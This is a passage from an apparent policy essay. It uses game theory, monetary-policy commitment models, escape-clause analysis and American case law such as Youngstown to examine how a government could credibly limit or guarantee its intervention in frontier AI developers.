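| The developer conceals | −2 | 0 |
| The developer reports, and the state responds as promised | −1 | 5 |
| The developer reports, and the state takes over | −10 | 6 |

Once the state had the report, it would get 6 from a takeover and 5 from keeping its promise, so it would take over. The developer foresees this and conceals, because a takeover would give it −10 and concealment gives it −2. The state ends with 0 when it could have had 5, and the developer with −2 when it could have had −1. As with the patent, the state loses the benefit because it is free to break its promise later.

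A fairly small risk of a takeover is enough to keep a developer from reporting. If the developer puts the chance at p, reporting is worth −1 − 9p on average, which is better than the −2 from staying silent only when p is below one in nine. After what followed the Fable report in June, a company might well put the risk above that.

Now suppose the state faces a penalty, c, for breaking its promise, such as heavy compensation, a loss in court, or a revolt in Congress. A takeover is then worth 6 − c. If c is more than 1, that is less than the 5 the state gets by keeping its promise, so it keeps the promise, the developer reports, and the penalty is never imposed. But the size of the penalty needed depends on what the state would gain from a breach, which can vary. If the report describes something truly frightening, a takeover might be worth 12 rather than 6, and a penalty that Congress had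 set with ordinary cases in mind would be far too small.

A legislator could also leave the state's incentives alone and punish concealment. Like a ban on building in the flood plain, this acts on the private decision that comes first. But if the developer is certain of a takeover, it will report only if the expected penalty for concealment exceeds 10, and that penalty depends on the chance of being caught. Whistleblowers and inspectors raise that chance, but they help less when only three researchers have seen the result and all of them own shares.

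### A game about a threshold

Forbearance has the opposite problem. The state announces that it will halt any developer that trains a model past a certain threshold.

| What happens | Developer | State |
|---|---|---|
| The developer stops short | 0 | 0 |
| The developer crosses, and the state tolerates it | 2 | −3 |
| The developer crosses, and the state halts it | −5 | −4 |

The state would much prefer that no company crossed. Once one has, however, the state loses 4 by halting it and 3 by tolerating the crossing, so it tolerates the crossing. A halt is worse because customers may already depend on the model, the armed forces may be using it, a Chinese competitor may be close behind, and some of the danger remains whatever the state does. As in the flood plain example, the developer expects the state to give way and goes ahead, because a payoff of 2 is better than 0.

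A penalty of more than 1 for failing to act would make the threat believable. So would any measure that reduces the state's loss from a halt by more than 1, such as requiring hospitals and banks to keep an older model ready as a replacement. In either case the developer would get −5 for crossing the line, so it stops short. The state then loses very little, because it never has to carry out the threat.

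In this game the developer stops short if it thinks the chance of a halt is more than two in seven, or about 29%. In the reporting game it had to be almost 90% sure that the state would show restraint. The exact figures depend on the invented payoffs, but the difference would probably hold with others, because a company can lose everything by wrongly trusting the state but loses only a project by wrongly assuming that the state is bluffing. If so, a government may find it easier to deter developers with threats than to get them to trust its restraint.

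The repairs can also work against each other. Suppose Congress, worried about takeovers, required a two-thirds vote before officials could issue any order to a developer. That would make both overreach and a justified halt harder, and developers would cross the threshold with more confidence. A penalty has to apply both to exceeding the ladder's terms and to falling short of them, while leaving the permitted steps easy to take.

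### How far the comparison with money holds

A handful of companies develop frontier models, and each can bargain with the government directly. By contrast, *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) assumes a public so large that each person ignores any influence of their own inflation forecast on policy. Anthropic and the Commerce Department settled the Fable dispute in eighteen days, which millions of wage earners could not have done with a central bank. Being so few gives developers some power to punish a broken promise, since the government notices at once if a major company stops cooperating. It also lets them ask for exceptions, so it is likely to help more against overreach than against forbearance.

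A central bank can usually tell when it has lost the public's trust, because wage demands and interest rates rise. A government that has frightened developers into hiding problems sees only fewer reports, which it would also see if the models had become safer. Officials who cannot see the damage from overreach have little reason to stop. In the reporting game, the state gets 0 and may never learn that it could have had 5.

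The economists' models also assume that government and public want the same things. Developers want profits and independence, and some officials want control for its own sake, so governments will break some promises to AI companies because their interests conflict. This makes a commitment harder to design, since it must bind officials who never shared its purpose as well as sincere ones under pressure. But the argument requires only that developers have some idea of how policy will respond to events, not that they forecast perfectly, as Kydland and Prescott pointed out about people in general. A company with lawyers and lobbyists in Washington surely has that.

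### Can a reputation replace a rule?

Neither game has later rounds in which the state could suffer for breaking its promise. A central bank sets policy repeatedly, so if it surprises people once, they will distrust it afterwards. Barro and Gordon's paper on reputation examines how much good behaviour the threat of distrust can produce without any law.

In this model, people trust a government that kept its word in the previous period. If it broke its word, they expect the discretionary level of inflation for one period and then trust it again. In the numerical example, a government that breaks a believed promise of zero inflation gains 8 now and loses 8 in the next period. But governments, like people, care less about later losses. If they give the next period a weight of q, a number below 1, the loss counts for only 8q. That is less than the gain of 8, so the promise of zero inflation fails.

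A looser promise can survive. If the government promises a little inflation, cheating brings a smaller gain, and the gain falls faster than the penalty. Barro and Gordon show that the lowest inflation the government can credibly promise is

(b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

With b/a = 4, a patient government (q = 0.95) can hold inflation to about 0.1%, and an impatient one (q = 0.5) to about 1.3%. A government that does not care about the future ends up at 4%, the same as if it had no reputation. Governments could keep stricter promises if people withheld their trust for longer, but the theory does not clearly determine how long distrust lasts.

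On the lower rungs of an escalation ladder, a government has a fairly good reason to keep its promises. Developers test new models many times a year, and a government that leaked one company's results or used them as a pretext for intervening would get less cooperation from the next. A takeover of the leading developers is different because it may happen only once, and afterwards there would be no independent developer whose distrust could hurt the state.

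Barro and Gordon found that reputation fails completely if everyone knows when the last round will be. Nothing restrains the government in that round, so everybody expects it to cheat then, whatever it did before. It therefore has no reason to behave in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The result is less severe for an AI crisis because nobody knows when one will come. The risk that the game will end only lowers q. If there is a 20% chance each year that this round is the last, a q of 0.95 falls to 0.76, and the best promise in the inflation example loosens from 0.1% to about 0.55%. People who expect transformative AI within a few years would put the chance higher.

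In the model, war lowers q and can also raise b, the benefit from a surprise, so reputation fails to restrain the policymaker when the stakes are highest. A policymaker who knows how large the benefit is before acting can partly compensate by keeping inflation unusually low in quiet times, at some loss, so that expectations stay low enough to benefit from a surprise in an emergency. A government might likewise treat developers scrupulously for years and then exploit their trust in a crisis. Developers would expect some overreach in a crisis from such a government, but they might still report the ordinary findings that come before one.

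Reputation also depends on people being able to tell whether the government cheated. Barro and Gordon's other paper warns that where they cannot, policymakers will blame bad results on outside events and claim fresh trust by announcing that a bad old regime has ended. The secret letter of June and the unpublished testing framework left outsiders unable to tell whether the government had cheated, and a new administration could easily claim fresh trust in 2029. The paper calls reputation a "fragile approximation" to an enforced rule, while granting that it seems to work acceptably in some areas. The government's reputation also matters to other industries and foreign allies, which would remain after a takeover of AI developers. A government that values their trust has some reason to hesitate, unless it can persuade them that AI is a special case, as it probably could after a catastrophe.

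### Paying for a promise, or removing the alternative

If reputation is too weak for the top rungs, the government needs a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes breaking its promise or makes breaking it impossible. Kydland and Prescott suggested simple rules, so that everyone can see a departure, and a procedure that makes the rules slow to change. For instance, Congress might pass a rule that takes effect only after two years. They made an exception for emergencies, which is reasonable for monetary policy because most interest rate decisions are not emergencies. But a decision to seize an AI company almost always would be, so the exception would cover the case the rule was meant for. A delay also wouldn't stop an official from ignoring a rule that is still on the books. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, later economists worried that simple rules cope badly with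 surprises, and many instead favored giving the decision to an independent body such as a central bank.

International relations scholars have a finer classification of such devices, because states make promises that no court will enforce. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply it to a promise by the United States that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of its rivals. They separate costly signals, which reveal a government's intentions or change its incentives, from "foreclosure guarantees", which remove the forbidden option altogether. They divide the signals by when the government pays:

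| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Does it deter a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Yes, if the cost is at least as large as the gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, with some of it returned if it keeps the promise | Yes, if the refund is large enough |

Patell and Guest had rival states in mind, but the reporting game leads to the same condition for tied hands. Examples would be a developer's right to fixed compensation if the state takes over the company outside the ladder, or a deposit with a third party that the state forfeits if it breaks the terms. A new federal testing institute would instead be a sunk cost. It may be an excellent idea, but it would be weak evidence of restraint, because a government planning a takeover would want the institute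 just as much.

Two of the difficulties Patell and Guest identify also apply to a government's promises at home. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that the gain from breaking a promise grows as AI improves, so a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a government that could control a far more capable system. The other, the type shift problem, is that governments change, through elections or the experience of power, so good intentions in 2026 are weak evidence of good intentions in 2030. Public anger, the usual penalty for a broken promise, is unreliable too. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country gained by it. Voters frightened by an AI disaster seem no more likely to punish a president for being too hard on an AI company.

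Developers are also less able than rival states to hold a government to its promise. A rival has its own intelligence service and army, whereas a developer has to rely on the courts of the government that made the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that Washington might keep a large stock of AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Such a stock could in principle back a promise to developers too, but it is hard to imagine Congress letting a foreign state settle a dispute between the President and an American company. Patell and Guest concede that such schemes are far outside current policy.

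Foreclosure avoids the need to find the right penalty for breaking the promise. In the paper's setting, it would mean building AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities or reliably refuse to use them, which nobody yet knows how to do or to prove to a suspicious rival. Against overreach at home, the state could decline to build the secure data centres and hire the engineers needed to run a seized model, so that a takeover would gain it little. But the sample ladder includes taking custody of the weights, and a state that couldn't run a model would gain little from that step even when the law allowed it.

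A government can more easily guard against its own failure to act. Suppose a developer's permission to run a model above the threshold lapses every ninety days unless an official renews it. If officials do nothing, the developer must stop running the model. The United Nations used a similar device in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a participant reported a serious violation, sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

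Patell and Guest consider going further, with mechanisms that lock or destroy a government's own assets as soon as sensors detect a breach. They are unsure whether such a mechanism should have an override. A powerful government might find a way to use the override to escape the penalty, but without one, a false alarm could do enormous damage that officials couldn't stop even if they knew it was false.

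## When is it better to leave the government free to decide?

Ordinary rules, like automatic penalties, can produce bad results when events differ from what the drafters expected. A government that stays free to decide avoids those mistakes but makes others, because its goals differ slightly from what is best for society. A small model helps to compare the two approaches.

### Two kinds of mistake

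This model uses invented numbers and measures intervention in rungs of the sample ladder. The best rung for society in a given situation is θ, which averages 3 (approval before release) and has variance σ² (the average squared distance from 3). The government in office prefers θ + b, where b is its bias, positive if it leans towards overreach and negative if it leans towards forbearance. Sources of such bias include time inconsistency and a taste for power. The harm to society from a mistake is the square of its size, so being one rung out does 1 unit of harm and being two rungs out does 4.

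A fixed rule that keeps every developer on rung 3 produces an average loss of σ². Discretion produces a loss of b², because the government sees what the situation needs and then goes b rungs too far or stops b rungs short. With σ² = 4 and b = 1, the loss is 4 under the fixed rule and 1 under discretion, so society does better with a government that always overreaches by one rung than with a rule that never responds to circumstances.

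A ladder's triggers, though, do move the state up and down with the evidence. If they track 80% of the variation in θ, only 20% of σ² remains as error, and the ladder's loss falls to 0.8, slightly less than the loss under discretion. The two losses are equal when the triggers track 75%. That break-even point rises to about 94% if the government's bias is only half a rung, and with a bias of two rungs almost any informative trigger makes the ladder better. So the case for a ladder depends on how well someone can measure danger and how far the government would stray without one. Someone who distrusts the government but thinks the available tests are poor should hesitate to support a ladder.

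The comparison makes discretion look better than it is. It ignores what developers do beforehand, such as hiding results because they expect overreach. If concealment added 3 to society's loss under discretion, even the rule that never responds would do as well. The comparison also assumes that officials see θ exactly. If they misjudge it with variance v, the loss under discretion is b² + v. With v = 0.5 that is 1.5, and triggers that track only 65% of the variation would do better.

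### Ceilings for a government that knows more

If everyone could observe θ, Congress could write it into the triggers and discretion would add nothing. The question is harder when only officials have the information, such as an intelligence report or the result of a classified test.

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, studied this case for a central bank. Their bank wants what is best for society, but it is tempted to surprise people with inflation, and it has information about the economy that nobody else can check. They looked for the best rule society could impose, including rules that depend on everything the bank has reported in the past. They found that the best rule is a legal cap on inflation, below which the bank is free to choose. The stronger the temptation, the lower the cap, until the bank has no discretion left. In their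 main example, where the bank's private shocks range from −3 to 3, it should have full discretion when the temptation is 0 and none once the temptation reaches 3.

The result assumes that each period's shock is independent of the last, that a higher shock always makes inflation more attractive, and that the distribution of shocks satisfies a regularity condition. Without the regularity condition, the best rule may depend on the bank's history. The first assumption fits AI badly, because a dangerous capability that exists this year will still exist next year. Halac and Yared have since studied fiscal rules for governments that face persistent shocks.

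Amador, Werning and Angeletos reached a similar answer in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006) by studying a person who is tempted to spend too much now but may also have good reasons to spend. They also applied their analysis to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do and privately learns how much a given year requires. The best fiscal constitution includes a spending cap. When the need is close to the greatest possible, the government asks for more than even the greatest need would justify, so society loses nothing by allowing the same amount for all such requests. A cap alone is enough if large needs do not become rare too quickly. For a government that gives public spending twice the weight its citizens do, this roughly means that a need 1% larger is at most 3% less likely.

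Amador and colleagues assumed that nobody could pay the government for restraint, and that its bias is proportional to the true need, so the bias is largest when the need is greatest. They also concluded that the best arrangement doesn't use wasteful penalties, which economists call "money burning", when the need is at the top of its range. Ambrus and Egorov corrected this in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showing that the best arrangement can impose such a penalty even on the government with the largest need. Society may therefore do better to permit an extreme step with a penalty attached than to forbid it outright.

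Ceilings help in the AI model too. Suppose the triggers still track 80% of the variation, the variation they miss follows a bell curve, and the government tends to overreach by one rung. If the law sets a ceiling a little over a third of a rung above the level the triggers indicate, and leaves the government free below it, the loss falls from 0.8 to 0.57. A ladder meant to guard against overreach should therefore state what the government *may* do rather than what it *must* do. To guard against forbearance, the ladder needs a floor, a minimum response that officials have to make, because a ceiling doesn't make a reluctant government act.

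### A price for leaving the ladder

The cap in these models has no opt-out clause. In a plain-language summary attached to the 2004 version of their paper, Athey and colleagues explained that by discretion they did not mean opt-out clauses for "rare exotic events", because everyone agrees those are needed. An AI emergency grave enough to make a government consider taking over a company would surely be such an event.

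Flood and Isard (1989) made the case for such clauses in *Monetary Policy Strategies*. They assumed that policymakers know neither the right model of the economy nor how likely the various shocks are. A policymaker who faces a rare shock could wait until formal study has established the proper response, but waiting does harm. Flood and Isard found that if time inconsistency is also a serious problem, it becomes attractive to combine discretion with a simple rule that anybody can verify.

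To add an escape clause to the model, let r be the rung that the triggers indicate, and suppose the government can leave the ladder at a loss of c to itself. If it stays, its loss, judged by its own preferences, is (θ + b − r)². It therefore leaves when this loss exceeds c, or equivalently when |θ + b − r| > √c. With c = 4, the government leaves only if its preferred rung is more than two rungs away from the one the triggers indicate.

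| Cost of leaving, c | How often the government leaves | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 76% of the time | 0.97 |
| 1 | 51% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.63 |
| 9 | 1% | 0.74 |
| No escape clause | Never | 0.80 |

A clause that carries almost no penalty in effect leaves the government free to decide. At c = 1 the government still departs from the ladder about half the time, and developers could reasonably treat the triggers as suggestions. The best value of c is close to 4. A government with a bias of one rung then exceeds the response the ladder prescribes only if the true need is more than one rung higher than the triggers indicate. In those cases society also prefers a response that is one rung too strong to one that is more than one rung too weak.

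The same clause works poorly in the other direction, because an overreaching government won't use it to do *less* than the triggers indicate until the true need is three rungs lower. The drafters could fix this by setting a penalty of 4 for going above the indicated rung and none for going below it, which reduces the loss to 0.47. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) likewise models a government that has promised to keep its exchange rate fixed and faces a different penalty for breaking that promise in each direction.

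In the table, a very high c merely produces a rigid ladder, but a real government could also persuade Congress to repeal the ladder in a hurry, or simply ignore it. If either would cost the government 9, setting c at 16 does not bind it any more than setting c at 9. Instead of invoking a clause that comes with a time limit, a published reason and a hearing, officials would throw out the whole ladder, including the parts that nobody objected to. So c has to be lower than the cost of repealing or ignoring the ladder.

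It also matters who bears the penalty. Obstfeld pointed out that a penalty borne by society as a whole cannot by itself make a policymaker behave as society would wish, and gave a salary cut as an example of one that falls on the policymaker alone. The table's figures are for a penalty on the policymaker alone. If society bore the penalty of 4 each time, for instance through lasting damage to an industry, the total would rise from 0.63 to 1.16, and plain discretion would have the lower total.

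### Who charges the price

No law enforces itself, so a legislator needs to know where c would come from. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argued that it comes from audiences who notice a broken commitment and can punish it. Mass electorates can inflict the heaviest punishment, but they follow few details and can't easily tell a justified departure from an unjustified one. Specialists can tell the difference and excuse a justified departure, but they are usually too few to hurt a government. Lohmann's ideal audience could both judge and punish, so c would be high when the government had no excuse and close to zero when it had a good one. No such audience exists, so policymakers have to combine several.

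For AI, the specialists might be judges, safety researchers and members of the intelligence committees. They could excuse a justified seizure only if they had seen the evidence, and most of them had not seen it after the secret letter of June. Voters would certainly notice a takeover of OpenAI. But if they are frightened, c can be negative, because they may reward a president for leaving the ladder.

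Lohmann showed in 1992 that an escape clause can work without anyone using it. A politician appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the politician does, but keeps the power to overrule the banker and accept a penalty for doing so. In ordinary times the banker ignores the politician's wishes. When a shock is extreme, the banker gives way just enough that overruling is not worth the penalty, so the politician never does it. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* describes the outcome as a rule under which the bank responds proportionately more to large disturbances than to small ones.

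A regulator applying the ladder's triggers could behave the same way. If the President wants to go three rungs higher than the triggers indicate and overruling costs 4, the regulator can offer one extra rung. Closing the remaining two-rung gap is worth exactly 4 to the President, who therefore has no reason to overrule. The regulator would need to know roughly what the President wants and what overruling would cost, and both are harder to judge in the first week of a crisis than in a dispute over interest rates.

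Obstfeld found that even when society sets exactly the right penalty for leaving, several outcomes may be possible, depending on what people expect. If workers expect the government to devalue, they demand higher wages. Employers then hire less, which gives the government a stronger reason to devalue. With the same penalty, a government that people trusted would not have devalued. Some of these outcomes are far worse than having no escape clause, and a country can suffer them for years without the government ever using the clause, because wages and unemployment stay high while people expect a devaluation.

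AI developers' fears could be self-fulfilling too. Suppose the government would like to be 1.5 rungs above the triggers. Leaving is worth 1.5², or 2.25, which is less than 4, so it stays. Now suppose developers expect it to leave and therefore stop reporting problems, and their silence alarms officials, who now want to be two rungs higher still. Leaving is then worth 3.5², or 12.25, so the government leaves. Either expectation would prove correct under the same law, and the legislator who sets c can't choose which one developers will hold.

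### Where an AI crisis may not fit

These models assume that policymakers know the range of shocks they may face, but not which one will occur. Lohmann called the alternative "deep uncertainty", in which people can foresee only that something unforeseen will happen. Suppose that one crisis in twenty is of a kind no drafter imagined, that the triggers fail to detect it, and that the right response is typically four rungs from the one they indicate. The average loss is then 1.56 under a rigid ladder, still 1 under discretion, and 0.67 under a ladder with an escape clause at c = 4. The clause improved the ladder only modestly when the triggers worked, but here the ladder does better than discretion only if it has the clause.

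That result depends on officials recognizing the new danger. If they understand it no better than the drafters did, and their choices are also typically four rungs off, the loss under discretion is 1.8, which makes it the worst of the three options. Aschenbrenner predicts that officials will face new and ambiguous evidence every week. This supports discretion less than it first appears to, because ambiguous evidence makes officials' judgement unreliable as well as the triggers.

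Lohmann's remedy for deep uncertainty was to design institutions that break safely. German engineers use the word *Sollbruchstelle* for a part designed to fail first, so that the rest of the machine survives and the repair is cheap. A ladder might include an emergency power to halt any developer for thirty days without a trigger, after which the order lapses and the ordinary rungs apply again. A government determined to break the rules could use this power instead, leaving the rest of the ladder intact.

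How much freedom a government should have also depends heavily on how common extreme cases are. Amador and colleagues mostly assumed that needs have an upper limit. In a footnote, they dropped that assumption and let very large needs follow a Pareto distribution, in which extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. For a government that gives its own preferred spending twice the proper weight, the best constitution leaves no discretion if the tail exponent is 2 or more. If the exponent is below 2, so that extremes are more common and σ² is infinite, the best constitution imposes no limit. Nobody can estimate this exponent for AI disasters, because there have been too few of them. Two legislators who agree about how biased the government is could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about extreme cases.

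As in the reporting game, a fixed penalty for leaving the ladder deters the government less when losses are large, because its gain from leaving grows with the square of the gap. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, assumed that policymakers break a promise with a constant probability, which the public knows. Under that assumption, an imperfect ladder is still useful. If a ladder without an escape clause fails a fifth of the time, the loss is 0.84 instead of 0.8. But an AI ladder would hold through minor incidents and fail in the worst one, when a mistake in either direction might be irreversible. The model's squared losses understate the harm from such a mistake, whether it is a catastrophe that the state could have stopped or a seizure of power that nobody can undo.

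Finally, the sign of b is known in the model so far. Central bankers can usually assume that politicians want more inflation rather than less, but a legislator in 2026 cannot tell which way a future government will be biased on AI. The administration that ruled out mandatory licensing on June 2 forced two AI models off the market ten days later. The bias can even change sign within one episode, if officials are reluctant to interfere with a profitable industry before a disaster but eager to be seen controlling it afterwards. Uncertainty about the sign does not reduce the loss from discretion. If b is equally likely to be 1 or −1, its average is zero, but the loss is still 1 every time.

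The best escape clause changes if we don't know whether the government leans towards overreach or forbearance. The lopsided clause, which sets a penalty of 4 for going above the ladder and none for going below it, produces a loss of only 0.47 when the government overreaches. When the government leans towards forbearance, the loss is 1.16, which is worse than under discretion, because such a government can go below the ladder without penalty whenever it likes. A clause with a penalty of 4 in both directions produces a loss of 0.63 in either case. A ladder that lets officials move at most half a rung above or below what the triggers indicate produces nearly the same loss, 0.62, in either case.

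Halac and Yared's *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure* studies a related problem, in which a central bank faces political pressure that changes over time and that outsiders cannot see. Under the best rule that the bank would keep, extreme pressure can move it from a strict regime to a lax one for a while, after which it returns to the strict one. The threat of the lax period keeps the bank strict the rest of the time. A government could return to an AI ladder in the same way after an emergency order, provided that independent developers still existed.

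## Can a law bind later governments, and will courts enforce it?

In practice, Congress would have to impose the ceilings and penalties in these models by statute. American law offers almost no protection against a later Congress that repeals or rewrites the ladder, but it offers considerable protection, at least on paper, against a president who acts outside the ladder while it is still law.

### Why a later legislature can repeal the ladder

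In Britain, Parliament can make or unmake any law, so it cannot bind its successors, and judges who find two Acts in conflict normally apply the newer one. A later Act can therefore bypass a special procedure set by an earlier one, as happened with the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011. That Act allowed an early election only if two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons agreed or the government lost a vote of confidence. In October 2019, Boris Johnson's government asked for an election and fell far short of two-thirds. The next day it introduced a short bill naming a polling date, which needed only an ordinary majority to pass, and the country voted in December.

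British judges have made some exceptions. In the *Factortame* cases, around 1990, they set aside part of a later Act because it conflicted with European law, to which Parliament had given priority in 1972. In 2002 a court said that Parliament can repeal certain "constitutional" statutes only in express words. But Parliament can still override earlier law by saying so plainly, as it did when it repealed the 1972 Act to leave the European Union.

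The US Constitution binds Congress, but Congress cannot bind later Congresses with an ordinary statute. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) describes an Ohio law that "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat. The Supreme Court held in 1879 that the word "permanently" did not bind later legislatures.

In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court let Mississippi ban lotteries even though the state had sold a company a 25-year right to run one. The company relied on the clause of the Constitution that forbids states to impair contracts, but the Court held that no legislature "can bargain away the public health or the public morals". Lawyers call the powers that a government keeps despite its promises "reserved powers". A developer with a long licence and a promise that it would face nothing heavier than testing would probably fare no better once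 the legislature decided that its models were dangerous.

Posner and Vermeule think American law should drop the rule against entrenchment. Applied to AI, their approach would be a law that lets the state take custody of a developer's weights only after a theft, and that requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers to repeal either this limit or the two-thirds requirement itself. Otherwise, a simple majority could repeal the two-thirds requirement first and then the limit. A majority could still try to evade the law, for instance by making developers "lend" their weights to a national laboratory. Posner and Vermeule answer that judges already have to identify evasions under every kind of law, including the Constitution.

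Their main argument for entrenchment is close to the economists' argument for commitment. A lender may charge a government less interest if repudiating the debt would take a supermajority. They also point out that ordinary statutes already balance stability and flexibility, since they last until repealed, but that some subjects need more stability.

Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) replied in defence of the traditional rule in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*. Others have argued that the original meaning of the Constitution forbids entrenchment. The traditional rule is still the law. Posner and Vermeule concede that the Supreme Court treats it as an axiom, and they take no position on whether judges should enforce an entrenched statute against a later legislature. The rule has some merit for AI, because the Congress of 2026 knows little about the systems of 2032, and a badly chosen trigger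 could do great harm if correcting it took two-thirds of both chambers.

### What makes repeal expensive

An ordinary statute is still hard to repeal. A repeal bill has to pass the House and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The president then has to sign it, or two-thirds of both chambers have to override a veto. A president who dislikes a ladder therefore cannot repeal it alone, and would usually need votes from some senators in the other party.

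The same obstacles make it hard for Congress to take back powers it has granted carelessly. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about emergency tariffs, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that once the courts read a doubtful statute as giving the president a power, Congress may find it almost impossible to retrieve, because presidents will veto any bill that takes it back. Drafters who word a halt power too loosely may therefore be unable to correct it later. The obstacles also do not slow Congress much when it is frightened. It authorized military force within a week of the attacks of September 11, 2001.

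A contract can require the government to pay if a later legislature changes the law. In the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by letting them count "goodwill" (here, roughly the amount by which a failing bank's debts exceeded its assets) towards the capital they had to hold. Congress ended the practice in 1989, and some of the banks immediately fell below the legal minimum. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), seven justices held that Congress was free to change the law, but that the government had broken its contracts and had to pay damages. The lead opinion read the contracts as promises to bear the cost of a legal change, which are easier to reconcile with the rule against binding a legislature than promises never to change the law.

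The government could sign similar contracts with AI developers, promising a fixed sum if it went beyond the ladder. The Constitution separately requires compensation when the state takes property. The contracts would have to be worded very clearly, because judges do not readily assume that a government has signed away a sovereign power, and the government can sometimes escape liability when it breaks a contract through a general public law. Damages are also slow to arrive, as the *Winstar* ruling came seven years after Congress changed the law and settled only that the government was liable. Taxpayers would pay the damages, and as Obstfeld objected, a penalty borne by society need not change what a policymaker does.

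Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, which creates a legal barrier to repeal, from functional entrenchment, which makes repeal politically difficult. Their examples of functional entrenchment include gerrymandering, admitting new states and transferring decisions to courts, agencies or international bodies. They question the case for policing only formal entrenchment, since both kinds can keep a policy in place against the wishes of a later majority.

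A ladder could gain defenders in this way. Inspectors would owe their jobs to it, insurers might set premiums by its rungs, and a developer that had paid to comply would resist an exemption for a rival. Their support would probably protect the ladder better than a two-thirds clause that no court would enforce. It would be uneven, though, because these groups have a much larger stake in the reporting and testing rungs, which they deal with every month, than in the limits on a takeover that has never happened.

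### The steel seizure of 1952

A president who leaves the ladder in force and acts outside it has a harder time in court. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), arose from a seizure of private industry.

After telephone and coal strikes in 1946, Congress considered whether the president should be able to seize plants to keep them running, and decided against it in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. The House rejected a seizure amendment by more than three to one. Congress instead provided for mediation, a board of inquiry and court orders that could delay a strike for up to 80 days. If these failed, the president was to report to Congress, which could decide whether the particular emergency called for seizure. President Harry Truman vetoed the Act, and Congress overrode the veto.

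In late 1951, during the Korean War, steelworkers threatened to strike. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, and the union postponed the strike while the board worked. The union accepted the board's proposals in March, but the companies rejected them, and the union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before the strike, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The companies kept their shares, and their presidents stayed on as managers for the government. On the sample ladder, this was control of management without ownership.

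Truman had other statutory options but used none of them. He could have sought an 80-day delay under Taft-Hartley, but many people saw that law as hostile to labour, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Selective Service Act of 1948 let him seize a plant that failed to fill a compulsory defence order. The Defense Production Act then still let him requisition property, but his lawyers dismissed that power as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". His government instead argued in court that the president had inherent power to avert a national catastrophe. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress did nothing.

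On April 30 a trial judge, David Pine, ordered Sawyer to give back the mills, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against the government. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

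Several justices in the majority cared most about what Congress had already decided. Felix Frankfurter counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which Congress had allowed seizures, always with limits, and treated its refusal to do so in 1947 as equivalent to a written prohibition. Tom Clark thought the president had considerable power in a grave emergency, but only where Congress had not prescribed a procedure. He relied on an 1804 case about a ship called the *Flying Fish*. Congress had authorized the navy to seize American ships sailing *to* French ports, and the president had also ordered the seizure of ships coming *from* them. The Court held that the president had no authority to give that order.

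The three dissenters answered that Congress itself had ordered a huge military build-up, which the president could not carry out without steel. A future president could make a similar argument about AI if Congress had paid for weapons and intelligence systems that depended on a developer's models.

### Jackson's three categories

The opinion later courts have used most is Justice Robert Jackson's, which sorted presidential acts by what Congress had said about them. The AI examples in the last column are illustrations.

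| Congress's position | The president's legal strength | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It has authorized the act | Greatest | Officials take custody of weights after the ladder's trigger, by its procedure |
| 2. It has neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain; Jackson called this a "zone of twilight" | Officials take custody when no statute deals with the subject |
| 3. It has expressly or impliedly refused | Weakest | Officials take custody by a route that the ladder excludes |

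In the second category, Jackson expected the outcome to depend on "the imperatives of events" more than on legal theory. Those imperatives would favor a president who seized a developer in the middle of a catastrophe. A ladder that names its procedure and excludes other routes would move the same seizure into the third category, where the president can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

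The first category gives a president a reason to use the ladder. Jackson wrote that a seizure under an Act of Congress would enjoy "the strongest of presumptions", with a heavy burden of proof on anyone who challenged it. An official gets that protection only by waiting for the trigger and holding the required hearing. This could matter a good deal in a moderate crisis, because government lawyers who advised skipping those steps would be giving up a concrete legal advantage.

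But *Youngstown* supports a ladder less than it first appears to if the statute only implies that other routes are excluded. Frankfurter inferred a prohibition largely from Congress's rejection of a proposal. Today's Court is much less willing to draw conclusions from legislative history, and in the tariff case Gorsuch warned of the "pitfalls" of relying on it. A committee report explaining that the ladder was meant to be the only route might persuade few of the current justices.

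### How a president could still win

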